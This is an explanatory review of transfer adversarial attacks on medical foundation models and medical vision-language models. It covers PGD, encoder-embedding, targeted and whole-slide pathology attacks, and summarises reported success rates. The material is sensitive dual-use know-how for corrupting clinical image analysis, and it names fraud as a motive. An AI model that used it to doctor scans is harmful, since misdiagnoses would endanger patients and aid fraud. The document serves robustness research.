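# Transfer attacks on medical foundation models and medical vision-language models

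## Medical foundation models and how an attack passes from one model to another

A medical foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad medical data, or adapt from a general-purpose model, and then reuse for many clinical tasks. The same model may underlie a tumour classifier, an image search tool and a program that drafts radiology reports. A transfer attack is a way to make such a model fail without access to its internals. The attacker picks a model whose weights are available (the surrogate), uses it to work out a change to an image that a person would probably not notice, and feeds the altered image to a different model (the victim).

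Attacks on medical imaging are older than medical foundation models. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists examples from 2018 onward, against networks trained for tasks such as classifying skin lesions or outlining structures in brain scans. Dong, Chen and colleagues think money is the most likely motive, since a doctored scan could get a false claim past an automated reimbursement system. More recently, many clinical tools have been built on shared foundation models, which anyone can often download.

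### One encoder, many heads

Most medical imaging software still performs a single task, and training it takes many expert-labelled scans, according to AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026), a press release for a review of the field. Foundation models reduce the need for these labels by learning first from data that nobody has labelled by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (Khan, Leem and colleagues, 2024) describes them as large models, often trained by self-supervision, that serve as a base for a wide range of downstream tasks. In self-supervision, the training task comes from the data itself, such as predicting the next word of a text.

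For images, the reusable part is the encoder $E$. It turns an image $x$ into an embedding $E(x)$, a list of numbers, usually several hundred or more. A clinical task $k$ then needs only a head $h_k$, a small component that turns the embedding into an answer:

$$\hat y_k = h_k(E(x)).$$

The simplest head is linear, $h_k(z) = W_k z + b_k$. For each possible diagnosis, it computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers plus a constant, and it predicts the diagnosis with the largest result. A hospital can fit $W_k$ and $b_k$ on a modest number of labelled images and keep the encoder frozen, meaning that its weights don't change. Developers who want more accuracy can instead fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on their own images, so that its weights differ from the public version. The choice matters to an attacker because a frozen public encoder inside a private product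 is identical to the one the attacker can download.

### Four families of victim

Biomedical CLIP models descend from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pretraining), a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder together. Training pushes the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, with closeness measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *BiomedCLIP*, applied the method to 15 million figures and captions from 4.4 million scientific articles in PubMed Central, a public archive. Their model can classify images with no trained head at all. The user writes a short sentence $p_c$ for each diagnosis $c$, and the text encoder $T$ embeds it; the answer is whichever sentence lies closest to the image:

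$$\hat y = \arg\max_c \ \cos\big(E(x),\, T(p_c)\big).$$

Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Zhang and colleagues also used BiomedCLIP to search for images by caption, classify images with linear heads and answer questions about scans, so it is a fair example of one encoder used for several tasks. PMC-CLIP is a similar model trained on a smaller set of 1.6 million pairs, also from PubMed Central. *PhenoLIP* (2026) compares both with BIOMEDICA, a newer model trained on 24 million pairs.

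With a promptable segmentation model, a user clicks on an organ or draws a box around a tumour, and the model returns a mask marking the pixels that belong to it. Most of these models are derived from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained on over 11 million ordinary images. MedSAM is a medical version, fine-tuned from SAM's public weights on about 1.57 million medical training examples. As Khan and colleagues describe it, an image encoder extracts features and a mask decoder turns them into the mask, so the decoder acts as the head. Other groups keep most of SAM frozen and train a few small inserted layers.

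Pathology encoders work on microscope slides of tissue. A scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process whole, so the software cuts it into square patches and embeds them one at a time. Another component combines the patch embeddings into a prediction about the slide. Prominent pathology encoders include UNI2-h (from Faisal Mahmood's laboratory at Harvard), Virchow2 (from the company Paige, with Microsoft) and Prov-GigaPath (from Microsoft and the Providence health system). Developers use these encoders to build tools that sort cancers into subtypes, predict mutations and estimate survival. An attacker may need to perturb many patches, because corrupting only a few may not change the prediction about the slide.

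Medical vision-language models (medical VLMs) take an image and a question and write an answer or a report. An image encoder feeds a language model through a connecting layer. Much of such a system can be reused from existing models, as *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) shows. The team first trained only the connecting layer, a single linear projection, on 600,000 captioned images. They then trained the projection and the language model together on conversations about 60,000 images. The image encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the language model is in effect a very large head on top of it.

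MedGemma, Google's family of medical VLMs, uses an image encoder called MedSigLIP, which Google also released separately for classification and image search. According to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google made MedSigLIP by fine-tuning SigLIP, a public general-purpose encoder, on over 33 million medical image-text pairs, nearly all of them patches of pathology slides. When Google updated MedGemma to version 1.5, it kept MedSigLIP frozen and retrained only the language side.

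The latest version, MedGemma 2, came out in December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as Google's most advanced open model for healthcare. By its release, developers had downloaded the MedGemma family more than 10 million times and made over 1,000 derived models, according to 自由時報's *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, for example, is using MedGemma and other open Google models to develop tools for outpatient triage and skin screening.

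### How an attacker computes a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a pattern $\delta$ that an attacker adds to an image $x$ so that a model $f$ gets the altered image $x+\delta$ wrong. The usual constraint is that no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

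where $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from $y$. The symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large.

The standard tool for this is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It repeats one update:

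$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t}\,\mathcal L(f(x^t),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x^t}\mathcal L$ contains one number per pixel value, whose sign shows whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the loss. PGD keeps only the sign and moves every pixel by the same small step $\alpha$ in the direction that helps the attack. Then $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ clips any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. The attacker recomputes the gradient on the new image and repeats the process, typically for ten or more steps.

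Suppose a grey pixel has the value 120, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A budget of 8/255 lets it end anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of at most 3.1% of the full range. With a step of 2/255 and a gradient that stays positive, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. A nearly black pixel with the value 3 can fall by at most 3, because the scale stops at 0.

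Changes this small can do harm because there are so many of them. A colour image of 448 by 448 pixels holds 602,112 values, and PGD can move each one in its worst direction. If a model's score were a weighted sum of those values, with weights $w_i$, moving each value by $\epsilon$ against the model would shift the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, that is the same as turning about 19,000 values of average weight from black to white. Real networks aren't linear, which is why PGD needs many steps, but Dong and colleagues cite an influential account by Goodfellow and others that says networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in much the same way.

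On a medical scan, the budget also corresponds to a physical quantity, which depends on how the software prepares the image. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and air about −1,000. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google maps these values onto 256 levels in each of three colour channels. Red covers −1,024 to 1,024, green covers −135 to 215, and blue covers 0 to 80. A budget of eight levels therefore equals about 64 Hounsfield units in red, 11 in green and 2.5 in blue. An attacker who edits the finished colour image can change each channel independently. Someone who could alter only the underlying scan would have far less freedom, because a shift of 3 units in brain tissue would exceed the blue channel's budget.

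PGD adapts easily to other aims. The attack written out above is untargeted, so any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with a chosen wrong answer and takes steps that lower the loss. For a universal perturbation, the attacker sums the loss over many images and optimises a single $\delta$ to add to every image. An embedding attack uses the distance between $E(x+\delta)$ and $E(x)$ as the loss, so it needs no diagnosis.

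### What the attacker has to know

PGD uses the model's gradient, which an attacker needs the weights to compute. An attacker who has the victim model's weights can run PGD on it directly, which is called a white-box attack. This mostly serves to show the worst case, since a hospital or vendor would not normally hand over its finished model.

A query-based attack doesn't need the victim model's weights, but it does need access to the model's outputs. The attacker submits slightly different versions of an image and estimates the gradient from the changes in the output probabilities. This is slow. Raising and lowering each of the image's 602,112 values in turn would take about 1.2 million queries for a single gradient. Practical methods need far fewer, but the operators of a clinical system that logs its inputs might well notice the queries.

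A transfer attack needs neither. The attacker runs PGD on the surrogate, with full access, and sends the finished image to the victim once. They still need a way to submit the image, and it helps to know how the victim resizes and rescales its inputs, since resizing can blur away a fine pattern. Above all, the surrogate must resemble the victim closely enough for the same pattern to work on both. Dong and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attacks that use queries and call transfer attacks "no-box", while many other researchers call both "black-box".

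### Three relations between surrogate and victim

How closely the two models resemble each other depends largely on where the victim came from.

In the same-encoder case, the attacker has the victim's encoder, and only the head is unknown. For example, an attacker who downloads MedSigLIP gets nearly the same encoder that MedGemma 1.5 uses. The separate release takes images of 448 by 448 pixels and MedGemma takes 896 by 896, but the weights are identical except for the positional embeddings, which encode where each piece of the image sits. The attacker still has to guess which encoder the victim uses. LLaVA-Med normally uses a public CLIP encoder, but *Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024) notes that developers can swap in BiomedCLIP, and Zhang and colleagues describe a version that has it. A perturbation made on BiomedCLIP would be a same-encoder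 attack only against the BiomedCLIP version of LLaVA-Med.

In the fine-tuned-descendant case, the victim's developers started from a public model that the attacker also has and trained it further. MedSAM was trained from SAM in this way, and MedSigLIP from SigLIP. The further training changes the weights, though perhaps not by much. Google, for example, gave medical images a weight of only 2% in MedSigLIP's training mixture to preserve what SigLIP could already do. This case is probably common in practice, partly because Google tells developers to fine-tune and validate MedGemma 2 for their own purpose before any clinical use.

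In the independent-model case, different teams pretrained the surrogate and the victim separately, and neither model uses the other's weights. BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP are such a pair, as are UNI2-h and Virchow2. Independence is a matter of degree, however. BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP both learned from figures in PubMed Central, so they must share many training images. Distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of older ones, also makes models less independent. *Unifying Biomedical Vision-Language Expertise* (2025) presents a model distilled from nine biomedical CLIP models, including BiomedCLIP and PMC-CLIP. The distilled model may share some of their weaknesses.

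All three cases raise the question of whether building many clinical tasks on one pretrained model lets a single perturbation harm them all. A shared encoder makes this possible. If a perturbation moves the embedding by $\Delta z$, the scores of every task $k$ with a linear head $W_k$ move by $W_k\,\Delta z$. But a task is largely unaffected if its head gives little weight to the directions in which the embedding moved, so the damage could be widespread or limited to some tasks. Even widespread damage wouldn't show that the shared encoder was the cause, because the same perturbation might also fool models that share no weights with the surrogate.

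## How an attack on an encoder reaches tasks the attacker does not know

An attacker who has a victim's encoder but not its head can't compute the gradient of the diagnosis, but can compute the gradient of the embedding, which depends only on the encoder. An embedding attack uses this gradient to change the image so that its embedding shifts, in the hope that whatever head the victim uses will then give a wrong answer. Researchers developed the idea on ordinary photographs of animals, traffic signs and street scenes, with general-purpose encoders such as CLIP.

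### The attack step by step

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, give a clear version. The attacker first embeds a set of ordinary images and averages the results to get a mean embedding $\mu$. They then look for the perturbation that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \cos\big(E(x+\delta)-\mu,\ E(x)-\mu\big),$$

using PGD:

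1. Pass the clean image through the encoder, subtract $\mu$ and store the result.
2. Pass the altered image through the encoder and subtract $\mu$ again.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the two results.
4. Take one PGD step that lowers this similarity, within a budget of 8/255, then return to step 2.

Pulfer and colleagues repeat this for 50 rounds without using a label, a head or a task. They subtract the mean because cosine similarity measures an angle from the origin, and some encoders place all their embeddings well to one side of it. Other versions of the attack do not subtract the mean and maximise plain distance instead.

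### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two input values, and the encoder multiplies them by 10 and 1, so that $E(x_1, x_2) = (10x_1,\, x_2)$. The attacker can add a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most 0.1. Changing $x_2$ by 0.1 moves the embedding by 0.1, while changing $x_1$ by the same amount moves it by 1. The attacker therefore picks $\delta = (0.1, 0)$, which changes the embedding by $\Delta z = (1, 0)$.

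Three heads that the attacker has never seen read this embedding. Head A has weights $(1, 0.5)$, head B has $(-0.8, 1)$ and head C has $(0, 1)$. Multiplying each set of weights by $\Delta z$ shows that A's score rises by 1, B's falls by 0.8 and C's doesn't change. (With PGD's separate limit of 0.1 on each input, the attacker would change both, and the shifts would be 1.05, −0.7 and 0.1, which is much the same.)

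Head C is safe because its score does not change along the direction in which the embedding moved. For A and B, the outcome depends on the score of the patient's clean image. Suppose each head reports a disease when its score is above zero, and both correctly give the clean image −0.6. Head A ends at 0.4 and reports a disease that isn't there. Head B ends at −1.4, so it still correctly reports no disease, with more confidence. The opposite perturbation, $(-0.1, 0)$, moves the embedding just as far, but it fools B and leaves A correct. If A had started at −1.5, neither perturbation would have fooled it.

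A large displacement therefore causes an error only if it shifts the head's score in the right direction and by more than the head's margin, which is the gap between the clean score and the decision threshold. An attacker who maximises plain distance can't choose that direction. The distance has no useful gradient at the clean image, so the attacker has to start from a little random noise, and in this example the noise determines which way the embedding moves.

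Suppose the attacker sends the same $\delta$ to two victims with other encoders. The first victim's developers fine-tuned the public encoder, and it now multiplies the inputs by 7 and 3. The second victim uses an encoder trained by a different team, which multiplies them by 1 and 10.

| Victim's encoder | Embedding moves by | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the attacker's (10, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
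| Fine-tuned descendant (7, 3) | (0.7, 0) | 0.7 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Independent (1, 10) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 |

If head A still gives the clean image a score of −0.6, the attack raises the fine-tuned victim's score to 0.1, which is barely wrong, and the independent victim's to −0.5, which is still right. The independent victim is no more robust, because changing the other input by 0.1 would have moved its embedding by 1, but the attacker could not have known that.

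### One noise pattern for every image

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) encountered the problem of useless displacement in real encoders. Their method, AdvEncoder, searches for a universal perturbation and assumes that the attacker has the encoder but knows neither its pretraining data nor the downstream task. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) assume a similar attacker when they test a defence based on adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training on attacked images.

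When Zhou and colleagues plotted embeddings under an older universal attack, many images had moved but stayed inside their own class. Others had left their class, only for the downstream model to classify them correctly again after fine-tuning had redrawn the boundaries. AdvEncoder therefore tries to push every image well clear of its class. A small network $G$ turns a fixed random vector $v$ into a noise pattern $\delta = G(v)$, and the attacker trains $G$ to minimise

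$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{adv} + 5\,\mathcal L_{hfc} + \mathcal L_{q}.$$

$\mathcal L_{adv}$ falls as an altered image's embedding becomes less similar to its own clean embedding, relative to its similarity to the embeddings of other images. $\mathcal L_{hfc}$ is the negative of the distance between the fine detail of the clean image and that of the altered one, so minimising it makes the noise disrupt texture, which image classifiers rely on heavily. $\mathcal L_q$ keeps the change to the image small.

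Zhou and colleagues tried this on encoders from 14 self-supervised training methods. The encoders were all ResNet18s, a small, rather old design, pretrained on either CIFAR10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) or the much larger ImageNet. The downstream tasks were four image classification datasets, including one of traffic signs. At a budget of 10/255, the average success rate ranged from 61% to 88% for encoders pretrained on CIFAR10 and from 67% to 83% for those pretrained on ImageNet. A visible patch covering 3% of the image mostly succeeded more often.

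These rates are high for an attacker who knows so little, but some of the attacked classifiers were already inaccurate. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the classifiers built on ImageNet encoders were right only 38% to 57% of the time without any attack, and an uncertain prediction is easy to change. AdvEncoder also did only modestly better than older universal attacks. On six ImageNet encoders, it succeeded on 53% to 62% of images, while the best older method for each encoder, which had access to a classification head, succeeded on 47% to 54%.

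### What the attacker loses by not knowing the head

Pulfer and colleagues measured how attacks on an encoder affect tasks the attacker does not know. They trained a classification head and a segmentation head on one frozen encoder, a small version of Meta's DINOv2, and attacked it in several ways. Each attack used the same amount of noise, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, or a typical change of about 2.5 levels out of 255 per pixel value.

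Without an attack, the classifier was 96.3% accurate and the segmentation head scored 81.4 out of 100 for overlap with the true regions. An attack computed through the classification head cut these scores to 0.0 and 19.8, and one computed through the segmentation head cut them to 40.6 and 9.2. The embedding attack, which used neither head, cut them to 0.1 and 11.6. It therefore damaged each task almost as much as the attack computed through that task's own head, and damaged classification far more than the segmentation attack did.

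The result depends somewhat on which part of the embedding the attacker targets. DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and produces one embedding for each patch, plus a "class token" that summarises the whole image. The figures above come from attacking the patch embeddings. Attacking only the class token reduced accuracy to 7.9% and the segmentation score to 19.2.

The sign and the margin matter little here, though they mattered a lot in the worked example, probably in part because minimising cosine similarity pushes the embedding towards the opposite direction as well as moving it a long way. In one of these tests, it drove the similarity between the clean and attacked class tokens down to −0.8, so they pointed in nearly opposite directions. If an embedding measured from the mean reversed completely, from $\tilde z$ to $-c\tilde z$ for some positive $c$, the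 score of every linear head, measured from that head's own average, would change sign too, so the attacker wouldn't need to know the head's weights.

The same attack worked on systems with more elaborate heads. On an image search task with photographs of Oxford buildings, a larger DINOv2 model's score on the easy queries fell from 87.9 to 1.0. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, by perturbing only its image encoder, SigLIP, the public model that MedSigLIP is based on. PaliGemma's caption score on CIDEr, which measures similarity to captions written by people, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Question answering declined less, with accuracy falling from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes/no questions and from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions.

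### From one CLIP encoder to more than 20 models

PaliGemma and the DINOv2 systems are all same-encoder cases. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tests a more varied set of victims, consisting of more than 20 published models that rely on CLIP in some way, across four kinds of task. Many of these models have encoders with a different architecture from the surrogate's.

Their attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, compares the clean and altered images at every layer of the surrogate, not just at the end. If $f_l^p$ is the clean representation of patch $p$ at layer $l$ and $f_l'^p$ is the altered one, the attacker minimises

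$$\mathcal L_{PRM} = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \cos\big(f_l^p,\ f_l'^p\big).$$

Covering every patch makes sense when the attacker doesn't know which part of the image the victim's task depends on. Covering every layer helps because some downstream models take features from CLIP's middle layers. Hu and colleagues ran 250 steps at 8/255 and randomly resized the image at each step so that the noise would still work on victim models that use other resolutions.

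With a mid-sized CLIP transformer (ViT-B/16) as the surrogate, typical results were:

| Task | Victim | Clean score | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | SAN | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Object detection, classes seen in training | Detic | 51.1 | 20.1 |
| Object detection, new classes | Detic | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | LLaVA | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| Question answering (% correct) | LLaVA | 54.1 | 37.6 |

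The detection results show most clearly how much the damage depends on the pretrained encoder. A detector can recognise a class it never saw in training only by using what CLIP already associates with the class's name. Under Hu and colleagues' best attacks, the six detectors kept on average 29% of their normal performance on classes seen in training and 14% on unseen classes.

Question answering was again the hardest task to disrupt, with models keeping about 67% of their normal accuracy on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models often guess from the wording of the question, which the attack doesn't change. This explanation is plausible, but it raises a concern for medical models such as LLaVA-Med, which is built on the general-purpose LLaVA. A medical VLM that kept its accuracy under attack by ignoring the scan would be useless.

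It is harder to tell which kind of transfer these results represent, because Hu and colleagues record whether the surrogate and victim share an architecture, and models with the same architecture can have different weights. The victims include models with the same encoder as the surrogate, models with fine-tuned versions of it, and perhaps some with encoders that other teams trained separately. FC-CLIP, a segmentation model that keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, allows a fairly clean comparison. When the surrogate had the same convolutional design as FC-CLIP's encoder, and quite possibly the same weights, the score fell from 57.0 to 0.9. The ViT-B/16 surrogate lowered it only to 24.8, but that is still less than half the clean score, so much of the attack carried over to a very different architecture.

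Hu and colleagues attribute this to the shared style of pretraining, and ran one test that supports their explanation. They replaced the CLIP surrogate with a network of the same architecture trained to classify ImageNet photographs. On a different dataset, the segmentation model CAT-Seg normally scored 46.2. Attacks made with the CLIP surrogate cut this to 4.2, while those made with the ImageNet surrogate were weaker but still nearly halved it, to 24.4. However, the two surrogates differ in the content and amount of their training data and in their training objective, so the test can't show which of these differences was responsible.

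### Attacking attention

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, asked whether the embedding is even the best thing to attack. In a transformer, each patch gathers information from the others, and an attention weight $A_{r,c}$ sets how much patch $r$ takes from patch $c$. Silva and colleagues minimise the overlap between the clean weights $A$ and the altered weights $A'$ in the last layer:

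$$\mathcal L_{atn} = \sum_{h} \frac{1}{(N-1)^2} \sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}\ A'_{h,r,c},$$

where $h$ runs over the layer's parallel sets of weights and $N-1$ is the number of patches. The overlap gets small only if patches stop drawing on the parts of the image that they relied on before. A second term pushes the embedding away as usual.

Which of the two terms does more harm depends on the task. When Silva and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers at 2/255, the embedding term alone succeeded on about 97% of images and the attention term alone on about 85%. The attention term did more harm on tasks that need spatial detail. At 8/255, it cut the CIDEr caption score of the vision-language model BLIP-2 from 1.29 to 0.08, while the embedding term cut it to 0.19 (on a scale 100 times smaller than the one used above). The attention term also degraded segmentation and depth estimation more. Using both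 terms gave the best result, or close to it, on nearly every task, so an attacker who doesn't know the task has little reason to use only one.

The attack hardly transferred to other encoders. Against CLIP itself, at 2/255, it stopped the correct caption from ranking first for 99% of Flickr30K images. Silva and colleagues then tried perturbations from the same CLIP transformer on other models. The success rates were 2.4% on ALBEF and 5.5% on TCL, two separately pretrained vision-language models, and 6.4% on a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder.

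The last of these figures seems surprising because Hu and colleagues' attack transferred easily from a CLIP transformer to convolutional CLIP encoders. But they attacked every layer and resized the image during the attack, both of which helped in their tests. They also measured segmentation, not retrieval. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

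All the attacks so far are untargeted. It might seem impossible to aim for a specific wrong answer on an unknown task, but Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, found a simple way to do it. The attacker picks a "threat image" $x_t$ and tries to give every other image the same embedding. If they succeed, then

$$E(x+\delta) = E(x_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h\big(E(x+\delta)\big) = h\big(E(x_t)\big) \quad \text{for every head } h.$$

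Whatever the task is, the victim will treat the altered image as it treats the threat image. The sign problem from the worked example no longer arises, because the attacker now chooses the target embedding, but the perturbation budget may be too small to reach it. In that example, the attacker could match a threat image whose embedding differed from the original's by (1, 0), but matching one that differed by (0, 1) would take a perturbation ten times the budget.

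Lei and colleagues trained a network to produce a separate noise pattern for each image, with a penalty for visible changes. When they used one fixed pattern for all images instead, average success on one of the tasks fell from almost 100% to 9%. Success also dropped to zero for some encoders when they replaced ordinary distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of the embeddings.

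The experiments covered ten self-supervised ResNet18 encoders, all pretrained on CIFAR10. When the attacker's training photographs resembled those in the victim's task, the victim's classifier assigned the attacker's chosen class to nearly every image. The attack was less reliable when they differed. With a noise generator trained on CIFAR10 and a victim that classified animal photographs from another dataset, the average success rate was 61%, and for three of the ten encoders it was between 21% and 34%. An attacker targeting chest X-rays would presumably do best to train on chest X-rays, which are easy to find.

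Transfer between encoders was very uneven. Perturbations made on an encoder trained with the SimCLR method reached the chosen class on eight other encoders about 81% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time on one of them, VibCreg. Perturbations made on an encoder trained with SwAV succeeded 56% of the time on average, but only 3.6% of the time on VibCreg, below the 10% expected from picking one of the ten classes at random. All the encoders had the same architecture and pretraining images, which made this a fairly easy version of the independent-model case.

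### When the victim has changed the encoder

The evidence on whether fine-tuning protects a victim is mixed. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned whole encoders on ten classes from each of their datasets and found that AdvEncoder still worked well. The targeted attack by Lei and colleagues kept average success rates between 84% and 100% when victims fine-tuned their encoders. But Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning nearly stopped their attack. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the original DINOv2 encoder and 92.4% after full fine-tuning of the encoder on ImageNet. With the two other encoders they tested, accuracy under attack after full fine-tuning was 87.3% and 84.5%.

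The most likely explanation is the amount of fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues say they fine-tuned on a small amount of data, and Lei and colleagues think their encoders' weights barely changed. ImageNet has over a million training images, enough to make an encoder's weights very different from those of the public version. The studies also used different noise, so this explanation isn't certain. Fine-tuning can also make the victim model's gradients point in different directions from the public model's, which attacks on fine-tuned versions of SAM have to account for.

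Pulfer and colleagues' results for low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fit this explanation. LoRA is a popular fine-tuning method that takes little compute. It freezes the original weights and trains only small additions to them. With LoRA, accuracy under attack rose from 0.2% to only 10.4% for DINOv2 and stayed below 16% for the other two encoders. If medical models behave the same way, adapting a public encoder with a few small inserted layers gives a hospital almost no protection. A more heavily fine-tuned model such as MedSAM might be considerably harder to attack.

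Pulfer and colleagues found that transfer between separately pretrained encoders was moderate and inconsistent at 40 dB, with no clear pattern beyond a tendency to work better between models that share a pretraining method. They then allowed more noise (32 dB, or about 6.4 levels per pixel value) and attacked three encoders using a fourth, iBOT, as the surrogate. Plain PGD reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy from its usual 90.5% to 85.5%. A stronger method, which randomly distorts blocks of the image at each step so that the noise can't depend too closely on one model, reduced it to 39.2%, and reduced accuracy for the other two victims to 17.9% and 13.5%. A failed transfer may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to differences between the two encoders.

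## Attacks on an encoder that several clinical tasks share

Pathology software can embed a slide once and reuse the result for several diagnoses, each with its own head. In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested how robust these heads are when an attacker alters the slide without knowing which tasks it will be used for. The attacker has the weights of every component up to the slide's embedding, so this is a white-box attack on the encoder. It is harder to fool a pathology encoder that the attacker doesn't have, as *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) does with a fixed noise pattern.

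### How a slide becomes one embedding

A scanned slide can contain more than a billion pixels. Liu and colleagues separate the tissue from the empty glass, cut it into patches of 512 by 512 pixels and keep at most 7,000 patches per slide. A feature extractor $\phi$ embeds each patch $x_i$, and an aggregator $\mathcal A$ combines the patch embeddings into one embedding $z$ for the slide:

$$f_i = \phi(x_i), \qquad z = \mathcal A(f_1, \dots, f_N).$$

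Xiong, Chen and Sung note in *A Survey of Pathology Foundation Model* that performance depends heavily on both parts. The three models that Liu and colleagues attacked, CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, have both parts pretrained, so a developer only has to add a head, which in these experiments is a small neural network.

It may seem hopeless to attack one patch when a thousand others stay the same. If the aggregator simply averaged 1,000 patches, the slide's embedding would move only a thousandth as far as the attacked patch's embedding. But many aggregators use attention, which gives each patch a score $s_i$ and weights it accordingly:

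$$z = \sum_i a_i f_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose all 1,000 patches have a score of 0, and so a weight of 0.001 each. If an attack raises one patch's score to 7, its weight becomes $e^7/(e^7+999)$, or about 0.52, and it contributes more than all the other patches combined. Liu and colleagues attacked the extractor and aggregator as a unit, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

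### Four ways to push the embedding

The attacker picks $K$ patches at random and adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to each, within the usual limit $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. If $\hat z$ is the slide's embedding after the attack and $d$ is its length, the attacker tries to maximise the mean squared change:

$$L = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (\hat z_j - z_j)^2.$$

Liu and colleagues adapted four standard attacks to this loss:

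- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size, $\hat x_i = x_i + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L)$.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes 20 smaller steps and clips the result each time, as PGD does.
- The momentum iterative method (MIM) also takes 20 steps, but follows a running total of past gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla L / \|\nabla L\|_1$, so that one unusual gradient can't change the direction much.
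- The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) looks for a small perturbation that still has a large effect, by minimising $\|\delta_i\|_2 - cL$ with $c = 1$. Liu and colleagues then clip it to the same limit as the others.

The FGSM formula can't be the whole procedure, because neither the squared change nor the plain distance has a useful gradient at the clean image. The code presumably starts from a slightly altered patch.

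### How much accuracy one patch costs

The main experiment altered a single random patch per slide, about 0.1% of the total, at a stated budget of 4/255. Liu and colleagues drew 300 slides for each of six tasks from five public datasets, and averaged four runs. These are the accuracies (%) before and after the FGSM attack:

| Task | CHIEF | PRISM | TITAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, oestrogen receptor status | 87.6 → 87.5 | 83.3 → 57.1 | 85.6 → 80.2 |
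| Kidney cancer subtype (3 classes) | 96.4 → 93.6 | 90.0 → 44.4 | 94.5 → 79.1 |
| Lung cancer subtype (2 classes) | 93.1 → 92.3 | 93.1 → 54.5 | 96.2 → 85.3 |
| Tumour detection in lymph nodes | 84.3 → 51.3 | 95.3 → 45.4 | 98.3 → 41.8 |
| Brain tumour subtype (12 classes) | 90.6 → 86.0 | 89.9 → 28.3 | 95.9 → 66.6 |
| Brain tumour, IDH mutation | 91.1 → 89.6 | 88.6 → 51.5 | 92.0 → 84.5 |

The paper's abstract says that accuracy falls by up to 20% in the worst cases, which seems inconsistent with its results. Across all 72 combinations of model, task and attack method, the median loss is about 12 percentage points, but 26 combinations lose more than 20 points and the worst loses 62. The median loss varies widely by model, from 1.5 points for CHIEF to 13 for TITAN and 32 for PRISM.

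The budget is also in some doubt, because the MIM results for kidney subtyping and tumour detection match, to the second decimal, those that Liu and colleagues list elsewhere for 16/255. The main experiment may therefore have allowed larger changes than stated, at least for MIM. This doesn't change the overall finding much, because in the runs listed under 4/255, MIM still cut TITAN's accuracy on tumour detection from 98.3% to 50.9%.

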